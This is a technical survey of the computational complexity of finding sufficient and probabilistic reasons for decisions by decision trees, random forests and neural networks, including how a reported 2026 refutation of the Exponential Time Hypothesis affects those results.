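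In a graph with four vertices and the arrows 1→2, 2→3 and 2→4, vertex 1 belongs to every dominating set because it has no incoming arrow. The set {1,2} is dominating because 2 has arrows to both remaining vertices, 3 and 4. The set {1,3,4} is also dominating, and removing any vertex from it would leave a set that isn't, but it is larger than {1,2}.

Barceló and colleagues give each vertex a yes/no feature and number the vertices so that every arrow runs from a lower number to a higher one. The decision tree tests the features from the highest number down, and continues along this main path as long as each value is 1. At the first feature i with value 0, it leaves the main path and tests the vertices that have an arrow into i. If any of them has value 1 the output is 1, and otherwise it is 0. For the example, this gives:

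| Feature on the main path | If it is 1 | If it is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | test feature 3 | output the value of feature 2 |
| 3 | test feature 2 | output the value of feature 2 |
| 2 | test feature 1 | output the value of feature 1 |
| 1 | output 1 | output 0 |

The decision to be explained is the tree's output of 1 on the input (1,1,1,1). Suppose features 1 and 2 stay at 1. If feature 3 or feature 4 is 0, the tree outputs the value of feature 2, which is 1. If both are 1, the main path continues through features 2 and 1 and also ends at output 1. So {1,2} is sufficient. The set {1,3} is not sufficient, because when features 2 and 4 are 0, the tree leaves the main path at feature 4 and outputs the value of feature 2, which is 0. For the same reason, {1,3} is not a dominating set in the graph, since it contains neither vertex 4 nor the only vertex with an arrow into 4.

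The same argument works for any acyclic graph. Suppose D is dominating and its features are fixed at 1. If an input leaves the main path, it does so at some feature i with value 0, so i is not in D. Some vertex in D therefore has an arrow into i. That vertex has value 1, so the output is 1.

If D is not dominating, some vertex i outside D has no arrow from D. We can set every feature numbered above i to 1 and all other free features to 0. The input then leaves the main path at i. Every vertex with an arrow into i has a lower number and lies outside D, so its value is 0. The output is therefore 0, and D is not sufficient.

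So the sufficient reasons for this decision are exactly the dominating sets of the graph, and a fast method for finding the smallest reason would also find the smallest dominating set. The tree needs only one test for each vertex and one for each arrow, so building it is quick.

This result is surprising because decision trees are the usual example of an interpretable model. Anyone can explain a tree's decision by reading off the path that led to it. But the path for (1,1,1,1) tests all four features, although two are enough to determine the decision. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) note in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* that a path can contain arbitrarily many more features than a subset-minimal reason.

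The deletion algorithm removes unnecessary features using only n checks, each of which takes linear time on a tree. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) notes that finding a subset-minimal reason takes polynomial time, but no polynomial-time algorithm finds a smallest one unless P = NP. In the example, deletion ends at {1,3,4} if it tries removing feature 2 first. If vertex 2 had arrows to 100 vertices instead of two, deletion could end at 101 features when two would be enough.

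Finding a smallest reason for a decision tree can still be feasible in practice, even though the problem is NP-hard. Checking whether a given set of features is a reason is quick on a tree, so the only hard part is determining whether a small enough set exists, and SAT solvers are often good at such problems. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *EXPLAINER* that a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver is enough to compute a smallest reason for any class of models that allows quick checks. One way is to do a binary search on k, using each call to test whether a reason with at most k features exists, which takes about ten calls for 784 features. Each call could still take exponential time in the worst case, but Arenas and colleagues point out that the trees in this field are often of moderate size and that SAT-based methods have worked well on them.

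### From short implicants to neural networks

For networks, checking a set is already hard, so proving Σ2P-hardness requires a source problem that involves both choosing a set and checking it. Barceló and colleagues use Shortest Implicant Core, which Schaefer and Umans define in *Completeness in the Polynomial-Time Hierarchy* (2002). The problem starts with a DNF formula (an OR of ANDs), an implicant C (a set of conditions that together make the formula true), and a number k. It asks whether at most k of the conditions in C are enough to guarantee that the formula is true. Christopher Umans proved in *The minimum equivalent DNF problem and shortest implicants* (2001) that the problem is Σ2P-complete.

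The problem resembles the search for a smallest sufficient reason. Turning the formula into a network and explaining its decision on an input that satisfies C is not enough to translate one problem into the other, because the input must also give values to any variables that C does not mention, and a sufficient reason could use those values.

Suppose, for example, that a formula has four data bits and two address bits, and is true when the data bit at the given address is 1. It can be written as an OR of four ANDs, one for each address. Let C be the set of four conditions that each data bit is 1. Together they make the formula true at every address, but no three of them do, because the address might point to the fourth bit. The answer to Shortest Implicant Core for this formula and C, with k = 3, is therefore no.

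But the network's input includes a particular address. Fixing just three features, the two address bits and the data bit they select, forces the output. So the obvious translation gives the wrong answer, whichever address we choose.

Barceló and colleagues solve this by joining k + 1 copies of the formula with AND, giving each copy its own version of every variable outside C. In the example there are four copies, each with its own two address bits, and all of them share the same four data bits. A sufficient reason now has to make every copy true. Three features can include address bits from at most three copies, so at least one copy has both address bits free. Only the data bits can guarantee that this copy is true, and all four are needed, so no sufficient reason with three features remains.

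In general, a sufficient reason with at most k features leaves at least one copy with all of its own variables free. The features it takes from C must then guarantee the formula by themselves, so C contains a short enough implicant. Conversely, any short enough implicant inside C makes all the copies true, because they share the variables in C. The two questions therefore have the same answer. The combined formula is no longer an OR of ANDs, but the reduction still works because a ReLU network can compute any formula.

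Even approximating the smallest sufficient reason is hard. If there is one more copy than C has conditions, the smallest sufficient reason is exactly as large as the shortest implicant inside C, so approximating one approximates the other. *Improved inapproximability factors for some Σp2 minimization problems* (Dick and Umans, 2009) shows that it is Σ2P-hard to get within a factor of n^(1−ε) of that shortest implicant for any ε > 0, where n is the size of the formula. So no fast method can guarantee a reason reasonably close in size to the smallest one on every network, unless every problem in Σ2P can be solved quickly.

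Li (2026), in *The Complexity of Auditing Disclosure-Robust Defeasible Explanations*, proves that a related problem is Σ2P-complete. An auditor receives evidence one item at a time, and new items can change the decision. For example, a lender might approve a loan because of stable income and low debt, reject it after learning of a recent default, and approve it again when someone guarantees it. The auditor wants the smallest set of facts after which no further disclosure could change the decision.

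Li computed the smallest sufficient subsets exactly for shallow decision trees on credit, income and medical data, and they contained only two to four facts. Exhaustive search was feasible because these models had only 6 to 12 yes/no features, which allow at most 4,096 different records. On artificial cases built from the hardness proof, the smallest subset grew in proportion to the number of features, and a greedy search returned subsets that exceeded it by a growing margin. The experiments suggest that short reasons are common in simple tabular models, but not that anyone could find the shortest ones in a large network.

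### Many trees at once

A random forest classifies an input by a majority vote among many decision trees. Audemard and colleagues show that checking whether a subset is sufficient is quick for each tree but coNP-complete for the forest. This is because a forest can compute any OR of m ANDs. It uses one small tree for each AND and m − 1 trees that always vote 1, so a single satisfied AND gives a majority. Deciding whether such a formula is true for every input is coNP-complete, and so is checking whether the empty set is sufficient for the forest.

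Audemard and colleagues illustrate the effect of voting using three trees that recognise *Cattleya* orchids from four features: (1) fragrant flowers, (2) one or two leaves, (3) large flowers, and (4) sympodial growth, in which each new shoot starts from the base of the last. For a plant with all four, the subset-minimal reasons are {1,4} and {2,3,4}. With features 1 and 4 fixed, at least two trees vote yes whatever the values of features 2 and 3, but not always the same two. Checking each tree separately would therefore miss the smallest reason.

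Audemard and colleagues also stated that finding a smallest reason for a random forest is Σ2P-complete. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) identify a gap in the proof and give a new one, again by reduction from Shortest Implicant Core. Their proof also covers weighted votes, as in boosted trees, and groups of linear models. The problem is therefore NP-complete for one tree and Σ2P-complete for a forest.

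Bassan and colleagues prove that the problem remains Σ2P-complete even if every tree has a constant size. Reducing the number of trees does help, because their algorithms go through the combinations of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have a million combinations, but a hundred such trees have 10^200.

If the number of trees in an ensemble is fixed, one can list all the subset-minimal contrastive reasons in polynomial time, then look for the smallest set that contains at least one feature from each. The second step is still NP-hard, because finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for a single tree, but SAT solvers are well suited to it. By contrast, for ensembles of linear models, checking whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete with only two models, and finding a smallest sufficient reason is Σ2P-complete with five.

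Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones when explanations matter. This advice helps someone designing a model, but it is of little use for existing forests, which often have hundreds of trees.

Audemard and colleagues explain such forests using a stricter condition than sufficiency. A "majoritary" reason forces the output of more than half of the trees individually, so it forces the majority vote. A greedy algorithm finds one quickly because it only has to check the trees one at a time. The result may contain unnecessary features. In the orchid example, {1,2,4} is a majoritary reason, but {1,4} is sufficient.

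Finding the smallest majoritary reason is NP-complete rather than Σ2P-complete. Audemard and colleagues searched for short majoritary reasons with a solver that keeps improving its answer until time runs out. The reasons it found were typically much shorter than subset-minimal sufficient reasons, which were produced by deleting features until no more could be removed without losing sufficiency.

### Does complexity measure interpretability?

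Barceló and colleagues propose using such results to rank models by interpretability. For a given question, one type of model is "strictly more c-interpretable" than another if the question belongs to some complexity class for the first type and is hard for a strictly larger complexity class for the second. The ranking assumes that the two complexity classes really are different.

By this definition, decision trees are more interpretable than multilayer networks for finding smallest reasons, finding smallest changes and counting completions. Perceptrons are more interpretable than multilayer networks for the first two tasks but not for counting. Neither trees nor perceptrons are more interpretable overall, since perceptrons do better on smallest reasons and trees do better on counting.

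The usual complexity classes do not separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs already work for networks with a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer theory that treats the number of changed features, k, as a small parameter. Assuming that this theory's classes are all different, they proved that 6-layer networks with limited-precision weights are more interpretable than 36-layer ones when the task is to find the smallest change.

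These rankings mostly agree with common opinion about which models are interpretable, and Barceló and colleagues present their work as a study of that correlation. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper objected that it simply defined interpretability in terms of complexity, without examining whether the definition was suitable. The reviewer considered interpretability inherently subjective and thought it would be more interesting to look for a correlation from a neutral starting point. The paper does compare its rankings with people's opinions of models, which are outside complexity theory, but it does not test how well anyone understands the models.

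A second reviewer questioned why a reason should have to be the smallest possible, and offered as a counterexample an OR of ANDs without negations, such as (a AND b) OR (c AND d). Most people would find such a formula easy to read, but the difficulty of finding a smallest reason depends on the formula's output. When the output is 1, a smallest reason is the shortest AND that the input satisfies. When the output is 0, a reason has to include a variable with value 0 from every AND, and finding the fewest such variables is NP-hard.

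The ranking also compares how computation time grows across whole classes of models, so it doesn't show which of two particular models is easier to understand. Perceptrons rank above decision trees for finding smallest reasons, but most people would prefer a decision tree with five tests to a perceptron with 10,000 weights. The time it takes to find an explanation also doesn't determine how hard the explanation is to read. A perceptron's smallest reason may be quick to compute and still contain thousands of features.

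## What the hardness results assume and what they leave possible

Each hardness result so far combines a proof with an assumption. For example, checking sufficiency on neural networks is coNP-complete, but that makes it infeasible in general only if P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Other conclusions in this field depend on stronger assumptions. One of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), turned out to be false in October 2026.

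If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can solve any problem that is NP-hard, coNP-hard, Σ2P-hard or NP^PP-hard. Showing that finding a smallest reason for a network is harder than checking one requires a stronger assumption, that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. The hierarchy is a sequence of classes in which NP is the first level, Σ2P is the second, and each later level adds another "for all" or "there is" to the question. It collapses if two neighbouring levels are equal, because every higher level then equals them too. This would happen if a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver were enough to find a smallest reason for any network, as they are for any decision tree.

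| Assumption | Status | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | open | no polynomial-time method checks sufficiency on every network, or finds a smallest reason for every decision tree |
| The polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | open | smallest reasons for networks and random forests are out of reach even with a polynomial number of SAT calls |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | open | some problems stay hard even when a chosen quantity, such as the number of free features, is small |
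| SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm | open | a theorem by Kozachinskiy about δ-sufficient reasons |
| ETH | refuted in October 2026 | claims that trying every possibility is essentially optimal |

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the satisfiability problem for formulas that are an AND of clauses, where each clause is an OR of at most three variables or negated variables. Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time, at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0.

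On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that solves k-SAT, the version with at most k variables per clause, in time

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

for any fixed k, apart from a polynomial factor. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every c. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had found without human input. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments. A month later, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof.

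*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the idea behind one version of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example. The formula (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3) has five satisfying assignments. Because the clauses share x2, we cannot count the satisfying assignments of each clause separately and multiply the counts. Instead, we write each clause as a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, and replace x2 in the second polynomial with (1 − T)x2 + Tx3, where T is a number we can choose. Multiplying the two polynomials and summing the product over all eight assignments gives 5 − 2T.

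At T = 0, the total is the count we want. At T = 1, the second clause contains only x3, so the formula splits into two independent parts, one with three satisfying assignments and the other with one, and the total is 3 × 1 = 3. Because the total is linear in T, we can use its value and slope at T = 1 to calculate that it is 5 at T = 0. For a large formula, the algorithm picks values of T at which the formula almost splits into small parts, counts there, and extrapolates back to T = 0.

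The improvement over brute force is tiny. A quasi-polynomial algorithm would take 2^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c. For a million variables and c = 2, that exponent is about 400. The new algorithm's exponent is about 700,000 if we set its unknown constant to 1, compared with 1,000,000 for brute force. Dias and Lima calculate that if the constant were 3, the general bound would beat brute force only for formulas with more than about 10^126 variables. They also worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, and found that it guarantees a speed-up only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. The algorithm could in principle run faster than its proven bound, but nobody has a practical use for it yet.

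It also applies only to k-SAT. In his Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow points out that it gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same problem arises when checking sufficiency. A 3-SAT encoding of a network needs variables for the neurons as well as the features, so a network with 784 yes/no pixels and 10,000 neurons becomes a formula with more than 10,000 variables. Cutting the exponent in the running time from 10,000 to 7,000 doesn't help, because trying every image takes only 2^784 evaluations.

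### What falls and what stands

The NP-, coNP-, Σ2P- and NP^PP-hardness results all stand, because the reductions behind them do not use ETH. Sharper claims about roughly how long the best algorithm must take have lost their support.

A network built from a 3-SAT formula with n variables shows the difference. It has one feature per variable and one hidden neuron per clause. Each hidden neuron computes ρ(1 − s), where s is the number of true literals in its clause, so it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if all of these neurons output 0, and 0 otherwise. As before, the empty set is sufficient for an output of 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. Under ETH, checking this would have needed 2^(cn) steps, so trying all 2^n completions was optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. That may still be true, but ETH no longer supports it.

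A slightly weaker claim, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, has survived. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put it forward in 1990, and Brunner, Demaine and colleagues propose going back to it in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026). They prove that it is equivalent to the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any ε > 0. For the sufficiency check above, this would rule out 2^(n^0.99) steps but allow 2^(n/log n). They also show that many other lower bounds still hold with the same small loss. The weaker hypothesis could also fail, and *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists disagree about whether it is reasonable.

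Brunner and colleagues also mention a conjecture that the new algorithms don't contradict. It holds that formulas with clauses of any length can't be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps for any ε > 0, ignoring polynomial factors. The network construction above also works for long clauses. So if the conjecture is true, no method for checking sufficiency on networks with n yes/no features can be much faster in the worst case than trying every completion.

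The assumption that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm is safer than either of these. If SAT had such an algorithm, so would every problem in NP, because a polynomial increase in input size changes (log n)^c only by a constant factor. That would overturn far more than a disproof of ETH would.

### When one quantity is small

Ordinary complexity theory measures running time against the total size of the problem. Parameterized complexity adds a second quantity, the parameter, to study whether the problem becomes easy when the parameter is small. Explanation length seems like a promising parameter, since people want short explanations.

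Two graph problems show how much running time can differ for the same k. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. An algorithm can search for one of size k by picking an uncovered edge, trying each of its two ends, and repeating, which gives at most 2^k cases after k choices. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other, and the obvious way to find one of size k is to try every set of k vertices, of which there are up to n^k in a graph with n vertices. With 784 vertices and k = 10, the vertex cover method takes around 800,000 steps and the clique method up to 10^29.

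Vertex cover is fixed-parameter tractable (in FPT), which means that some algorithm solves it in f(k) · n^c steps, where f can grow quickly but c does not depend on k. Theorists believe that no such algorithm exists for clique. This belief is equivalent to FPT ≠ W[1], because clique is complete for the class W[1]. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as clique, so if FPT ≠ W[1], it has no such algorithm either.

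Bottesch (2018), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, explains that ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP. Refuting ETH does not refute the other two assumptions, but anyone who uses FPT ≠ W[1] now has to assume it separately.

FPT ≠ W[1] is a considerable assumption. If a yes-answer has a proof of only about log n bits, a computer can try every possible proof in polynomial time, so being able to guess the proof doesn't help. Bottesch describes a theorem showing that, if FPT ≠ W[1], guessing helps as soon as proofs are longer than log n by any steadily growing factor, however slowly it grows. P ≠ NP requires only that guessing help for proofs of polynomial length.

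The new algorithms also give some reason to be less confident that FPT ≠ W[1]. W[1] contains a class called M[1], and Bottesch thought the similarities between the two were a sign that FPT ≠ W[1] might be nearly as strong as ETH. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, a version of ETH that the algorithms also refute is equivalent to FPT ≠ M[1], so M[1] is no larger than FPT. This does not settle whether W[1] is larger than FPT.

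### Verifying networks with few inputs

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to ReLU networks in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. They study the basic verification problem of deciding whether a network with d continuous inputs ever gives a positive output. In a sufficiency check, the features in S are fixed, so d is the number of features left free.

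A simple method works well for two-layer networks when d, the number of free features, is small. Such a network has one hidden layer of n neurons and an output that adds them up. Each neuron switches on or off along a flat boundary, and n such boundaries cut a d-dimensional space into at most about n^d regions. The network is linear in each region, so linear programming can find its largest output there. With 100 neurons, three free features give about a million regions, but ten give about 10^20. People would prefer short explanations, but these leave many features free, so the method is least useful for them.

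Froese and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard, so under FPT ≠ W[1] no algorithm can keep d out of the exponent of n. They start from a version of clique in which every vertex has one of k colours and the clique must include one vertex of each colour. The network they build has one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a vertex. They number the vertices so that no two pairs have the same sum, for example 1, 2, 4, 8, 13. Three ReLUs can produce a narrow spike, a function that rises from 0 to 1 at a chosen value and returns to 0. The network has two kinds of spike:

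- For each vertex, there is a spike where its colour's input equals the vertex's number.
- For each edge, there is a spike where the inputs for its two colours add up to the sum of its vertices' numbers.

Suppose that vertices 1 and 2 are red, 4 and 8 are blue, and 13 is green. An edge between 1 and 8 gives a spike where the red and blue inputs add up to 9. The other red and blue pairs add up to 5, 6 and 10, so none of them triggers it. A clique with all three colours triggers three vertex spikes and three edge spikes, for a total of 6. Without such a clique, the total is at most 5. Subtracting 5 from the output therefore gives a network whose output is positive for some input exactly when the clique exists. The network has only k inputs, so an algorithm that was fast for small d would also be fast at finding small cliques.

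Froese and colleagues also concluded that going through all the regions is "essentially optimal", and they extended this to deeper networks in September 2026, less than two months before the refutation. The claim relied on ETH, which implied that finding a clique of size k takes n^(ck) steps for some c > 0. FPT ≠ W[1] gives no such bound and is compatible with, for example, an algorithm that takes n^√d steps. For 100 neurons and 16 free features, that would be 10^8 steps instead of 10^32. Nobody knows of such an algorithm, but the theorem no longer excludes it.

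"Essentially optimal" does not refer to the constant c. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) notes that fast matrix multiplication finds cliques in about n^(ωk/3) steps, where ω is at most 9/4, so the exponent is at most 0.75k.

Molter describes a new assumption, proposed by Stefan Szeider, that could restore the claim. It concerns the problem of finding a clique that has one vertex from each of k rows of k vertices. Trying every combination takes k^k steps, and Szeider's hypothesis is that no single algorithm takes fewer than 2^(ck log k) steps for every c > 0. This would again rule out finding cliques in n^o(k) steps, and the reduction would extend the bound to networks. But the hypothesis dates from the week of the refutation, so it has had little testing.

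Verification takes polynomial time if the number of layers ℓ and the number of inputs d are both fixed. With at most n neurons per layer, the method takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps. Fixing only the number of layers is not enough, as the two-layer case shows. Fixing only the number of inputs is not enough either, because the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the network can have any number of layers.

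### Small explanations, shallow trees and narrow networks

Explanation size is another natural parameter. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2024) analyses explanation problems using parameterized complexity. Some basic answers follow from constructions described earlier.

For decision trees, checking one set of features is quick, so trying every set of at most k features takes about n^k checks. Assuming FPT ≠ W[1], no algorithm has a running time in which the exponent of n stays fixed as k grows. This follows from the problem of covering a list of items with at most k sets from a given collection, which is hard for W[2], a class that contains W[1]. The covering problem becomes a dominating set problem on a graph with a start vertex, arrows from it to a vertex for each set, and arrows from each set vertex to its items. Every dominating set contains the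 start vertex, which dominates all the set vertices, so k more vertices are enough exactly when k sets cover every item. The reduction from dominating sets then turns this graph into a decision tree, giving a decision that has a sufficient reason of k + 1 features exactly when the cover exists.

Limiting the tree's depth does make small sufficient reasons easier to find. A set of features is sufficient if it blocks every path to a leaf with the wrong label, by fixing at least one feature at a value the path does not allow. In the four-feature tree from the previous section, with the input (1,1,1,1), the paths to output 0 require zeros at features 4 and 2, at 3 and 2, at 2 and 1, or at 1 alone. The smallest set that blocks all four is {1,2}. In general, we can search for a set of k features by taking any path that is still open, trying each feature that could block it, and repeating. If no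 path tests more than h features, this takes at most about h^k cases. For a depth of 5 and a reason of three features, that is 125 cases, regardless of how many features the data has. By contrast, the trees in the hardness proof have paths as long as the number of features.

For neural networks, the problem stays hard even when explanations are small, because checking whether the empty set is sufficient is already coNP-complete. It also stays hard for networks with few layers, since the network built from a 3-SAT formula has only one hidden layer.

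A narrow network can be hard as well. Given a list of whole numbers a1, ..., an and a target t, let s be the sum of those ai whose feature is 1. Then

ρ(s − t + 1) − 2ρ(s − t) + ρ(s − t − 1)

is 1 if s = t and 0 otherwise. Deciding whether some of the numbers add up to t is a well-known NP-complete problem, so checking sufficiency is coNP-hard with just three hidden neurons. The difficulty comes from large weights. If the numbers are small, one can go through the features one at a time and list which totals are possible, and the list stays short. For narrow networks with one hidden layer, then, limiting both the width and the size of the weights makes checking feasible.

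### Worst cases and single models

All these theorems concern the worst case over an infinite family of models, so they don't rule out fast solutions for many practical cases. SAT is the standard NP-complete problem, yet solvers often deal quickly with large formulas from real applications. Random formulas also vary greatly in difficulty. Random 3-SAT formulas with few clauses per variable nearly always have a solution, and those with many nearly always have none. The hardest ones for solvers tend to lie near the boundary between the two, which Dias and Lima put at about 4.26 clauses per variable.

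A hardness proof does not predict how well a solver will do on trained models, because they are neither random nor built to be difficult. So far, SAT-based methods have done well on decision trees, but verifiers often time out on large networks. A better verifier might settle the same question quickly, so a timeout is not evidence that a network is one of the hard cases.

More basically, an asymptotic theorem sets no running time for any single network. "Polynomial" and "exponential" describe how time grows with size, and a single network has only one size. A fixed network with 784 yes/no features has 3^784 sufficiency questions, because each feature can be set to 0, set to 1 or left free. A table of all the answers would settle any of them immediately. No one could build this table, but complexity classes ignore the time needed to build it because that time is constant for a fixed network.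 Shih and colleagues' decision diagrams are a practical version of the same idea. Each model is translated once, and every later check is quick if the diagram turns out small.

Other kinds of theorem do not fill this gap. Direct proofs that checking a particular network needs, say, a trillion operations are a long way off. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), nobody has proved for any function in NP that the circuits computing it must grow faster than linearly with input size.

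So the theorems neither rule out verifying an explanation for a particular network nor explain a failure to do so. If P ≠ NP, they do rule out a general method that is guaranteed to give a correct answer in polynomial time for every network and every set of features, whether people or AI systems discover it. Every exact tool must therefore take more than polynomial time on some networks, restrict the networks it accepts, or sometimes answer "unknown". A developer who wanted to avoid scrutiny could use the reductions to build a hard formula into a network, so that checking its explanations would require solving the formula.

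## Allowing a small probability of error

An exact sufficient reason has to hold for every completion, however unlikely, which is very demanding for image classifiers. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that changing a small region of an image, for example with an adversarial patch (a sticker-like pattern designed to fool the network), can often change the prediction. An exact reason then has to cover much of the image, even if the object is small. Suppose that changing any five pixels within the same 5 × 5 block could flip the classification of a 100 × 100 image. At most four pixels per block could then be free, so every exact reason would contain at least 21 of each block's 25 pixels, or 8,400 of the image's 10,000.

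They propose requiring only that the output stay the same with high probability. A set S is a δ-sufficient reason for f(x) if

Pr over random z [ f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) ] ≥ δ.

For now, assume that features are 0 or 1 and that each free feature takes either value with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The probability is then the fraction of completions that leave the output unchanged, and δ = 1 gives the exact definition.

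Allowing even a tiny probability of error can make an explanation much smaller. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give the example of a perceptron with 1,000 features and a threshold of 1,250. The first feature has weight 1,000, the others have weight 1, and all are 1 in the input. An exact reason needs the first feature and any 250 of the others, because the rest might all be 0. If only the first feature is fixed and the other 999 are set at random, the output changes only if at least 750 of them are 0, which has a probability below 10^−54.

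A δ-sufficient reason can have counterexamples, and δ does not limit how easy they are to find. With 700 free yes/no features, a 99% guarantee allows more than 10^208 counterexamples. An attacker who designs a patch is looking for these inputs, so a δ-sufficient reason describes how the model usually behaves but does not protect against someone who chooses the input deliberately.

### Why the relaxed problem is formally harder

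Allowing a small probability of error makes the search harder in the worst case. A single counterexample refutes an exact reason, but whether a set is δ-sufficient depends on how many counterexamples there are, so checking even one set is a PP problem. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that for Boolean circuits and any fixed δ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether some δ-sufficient reason has at most k features is NP^PP-complete.

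Their hardness proof starts from a standard NP^PP-complete problem called E-Maj-Sat. The problem is to decide whether the first k variables of a formula can be set so that most assignments to the remaining variables make it true. Each of the k variables can be set to 0 or 1, but an explanation can only fix a feature at the value it already has. The proof therefore replaces each of the k variables with two features, u and v, which are 0 and 1 in the input. Fixing u represents choosing 0, and fixing v represents choosing 1. When u and v disagree, the circuit combines its output with an extra random bit, so the result is 1 exactly half the time.

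Take the formula a AND (r OR s), where we choose a, and r and s are random. Setting a to 1 makes the formula true for three of the four assignments to r and s, and setting it to 0 makes it false for all of them. In the new circuit, the options are:

| Fixed features | Probability that the output is 1 |
|---|---|
| neither | 7/16 |
| u = 0 | 1/4 |
| v = 1 | 5/8 |
| both | 1/2 |

Only the option that corresponds to a = 1 gets above 1/2. Fixing both features gains nothing, because they then always disagree.

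An explanation might also fix r or s, so the proof replaces each random variable with the parity of three copies, which stays random unless all three are fixed. The proof then completes the reduction by adding a few gates that move the threshold from 1/2 to δ.

### What sampling can settle

The PP part of this difficulty comes from cases where the true probability is extremely close to δ, and few users would care about those cases. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore define a version of the problem with a gap γ. The answer must be yes if some set of at most k features is δ-sufficient, and no if no such set is (δ − γ)-sufficient. Otherwise, either answer is acceptable.

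With this gap, we can sample completions instead of counting them. To check a set, we draw at least 2 ln 3 / γ² random completions and accept the set if the output stays the same for at least a fraction δ − γ/2 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value, shows that the test gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3. For γ = 0.05, this means 879 samples. Repeating the test and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as we like.

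BPP is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3, so the version with a gap is in NP^BPP. Most theorists believe that BPP equals P, which would make NP^BPP equal to NP.

Hoeffding's inequality also gives the number of samples needed to estimate a probability. To be within t of the true value, except with probability η, it is enough to draw

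M = ln(2/η) / (2t²)

samples. For t = 0.01 and η = 0.05, this is about 18,400.

| Precision | Samples for 95% confidence | Samples for 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 | 2,902 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 72,544 |
| 0.001 | 1.8 million | 7.3 million |

Raising the confidence level requires few extra samples, but ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many. The number of samples does not depend on the number of features or the model's internals. Anyone who can run a network 18,445 times can therefore check a claim of δ-sufficiency to within 0.01, even if the network is far too large for a verifier to handle.

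The stated confidence applies to one set chosen in advance. The deletion algorithm checks 784 sets for a 784-pixel image, and at 95% confidence per check, dozens of the estimates could be off by more than 0.01. Being 95% confident that all 784 estimates are within 0.01 requires about 52,000 samples per check, or about 40 million runs of the network for one explanation.

### Why even a rough minimum is out of reach

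Sampling makes it easy to check a given set of features, but finding a small sufficient set is still hard. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the size of the smallest δ-sufficient reason to within a factor of d^(1−α), where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant. Returning all d features is always within a factor of d, so no fast method can guarantee a much better approximation than that trivial answer. The theorem also holds for the version of the problem with a gap.

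The proof builds a circuit from a formula φ so that a short explanation exists only if φ is satisfiable. Suppose φ has 100 variables and δ = 0.95. The proof replaces each variable with an AND of 11 new features, all of which are 1 in the input. Fixing all 11 makes the variable 1, while leaving them all free makes it 0 with probability 2047/2048. An explanation can therefore represent any assignment by fixing the features of the variables that should be 1 and leaving the rest free. The probability that at least one of the variables left free is 1 instead of 0 is at most 100/2048, or just under 5%.

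The circuit outputs 1 if φ is true or if another million features are all 1. It therefore outputs 1 on the all-ones input, whether or not φ is satisfiable.

- If φ is satisfiable, fixing at most 1,100 features keeps the output at 1 with probability over 95%.
- If φ is unsatisfiable, the output is 1 only when all of the million extra features are 1. To reach even 50%, an explanation has to fix at least 999,999 of them.

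An algorithm that was always within a factor of 900 could tell these cases apart and so decide whether φ is satisfiable. Adding more features widens the difference, and any polynomial number can be added, which gives the factor in the theorem. Neural networks with a fixed number of layers and bounded weights can compute these circuits, so restricting depth and weights does not avoid the problem.

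Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, extends the result to decision trees under the stronger, unproved assumption that SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm. Under this assumption, for any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish trees with a (1 − ε)-sufficient reason of at most n^ε features from trees in which every ε-sufficient reason has at least n − n^ε features. For example, with ε = 1/4 and n = 10,000, the first kind of tree has a 0.75-sufficient reason with at most 10 features, while in the second kind every 0.25-sufficient reason has at least 9,990.

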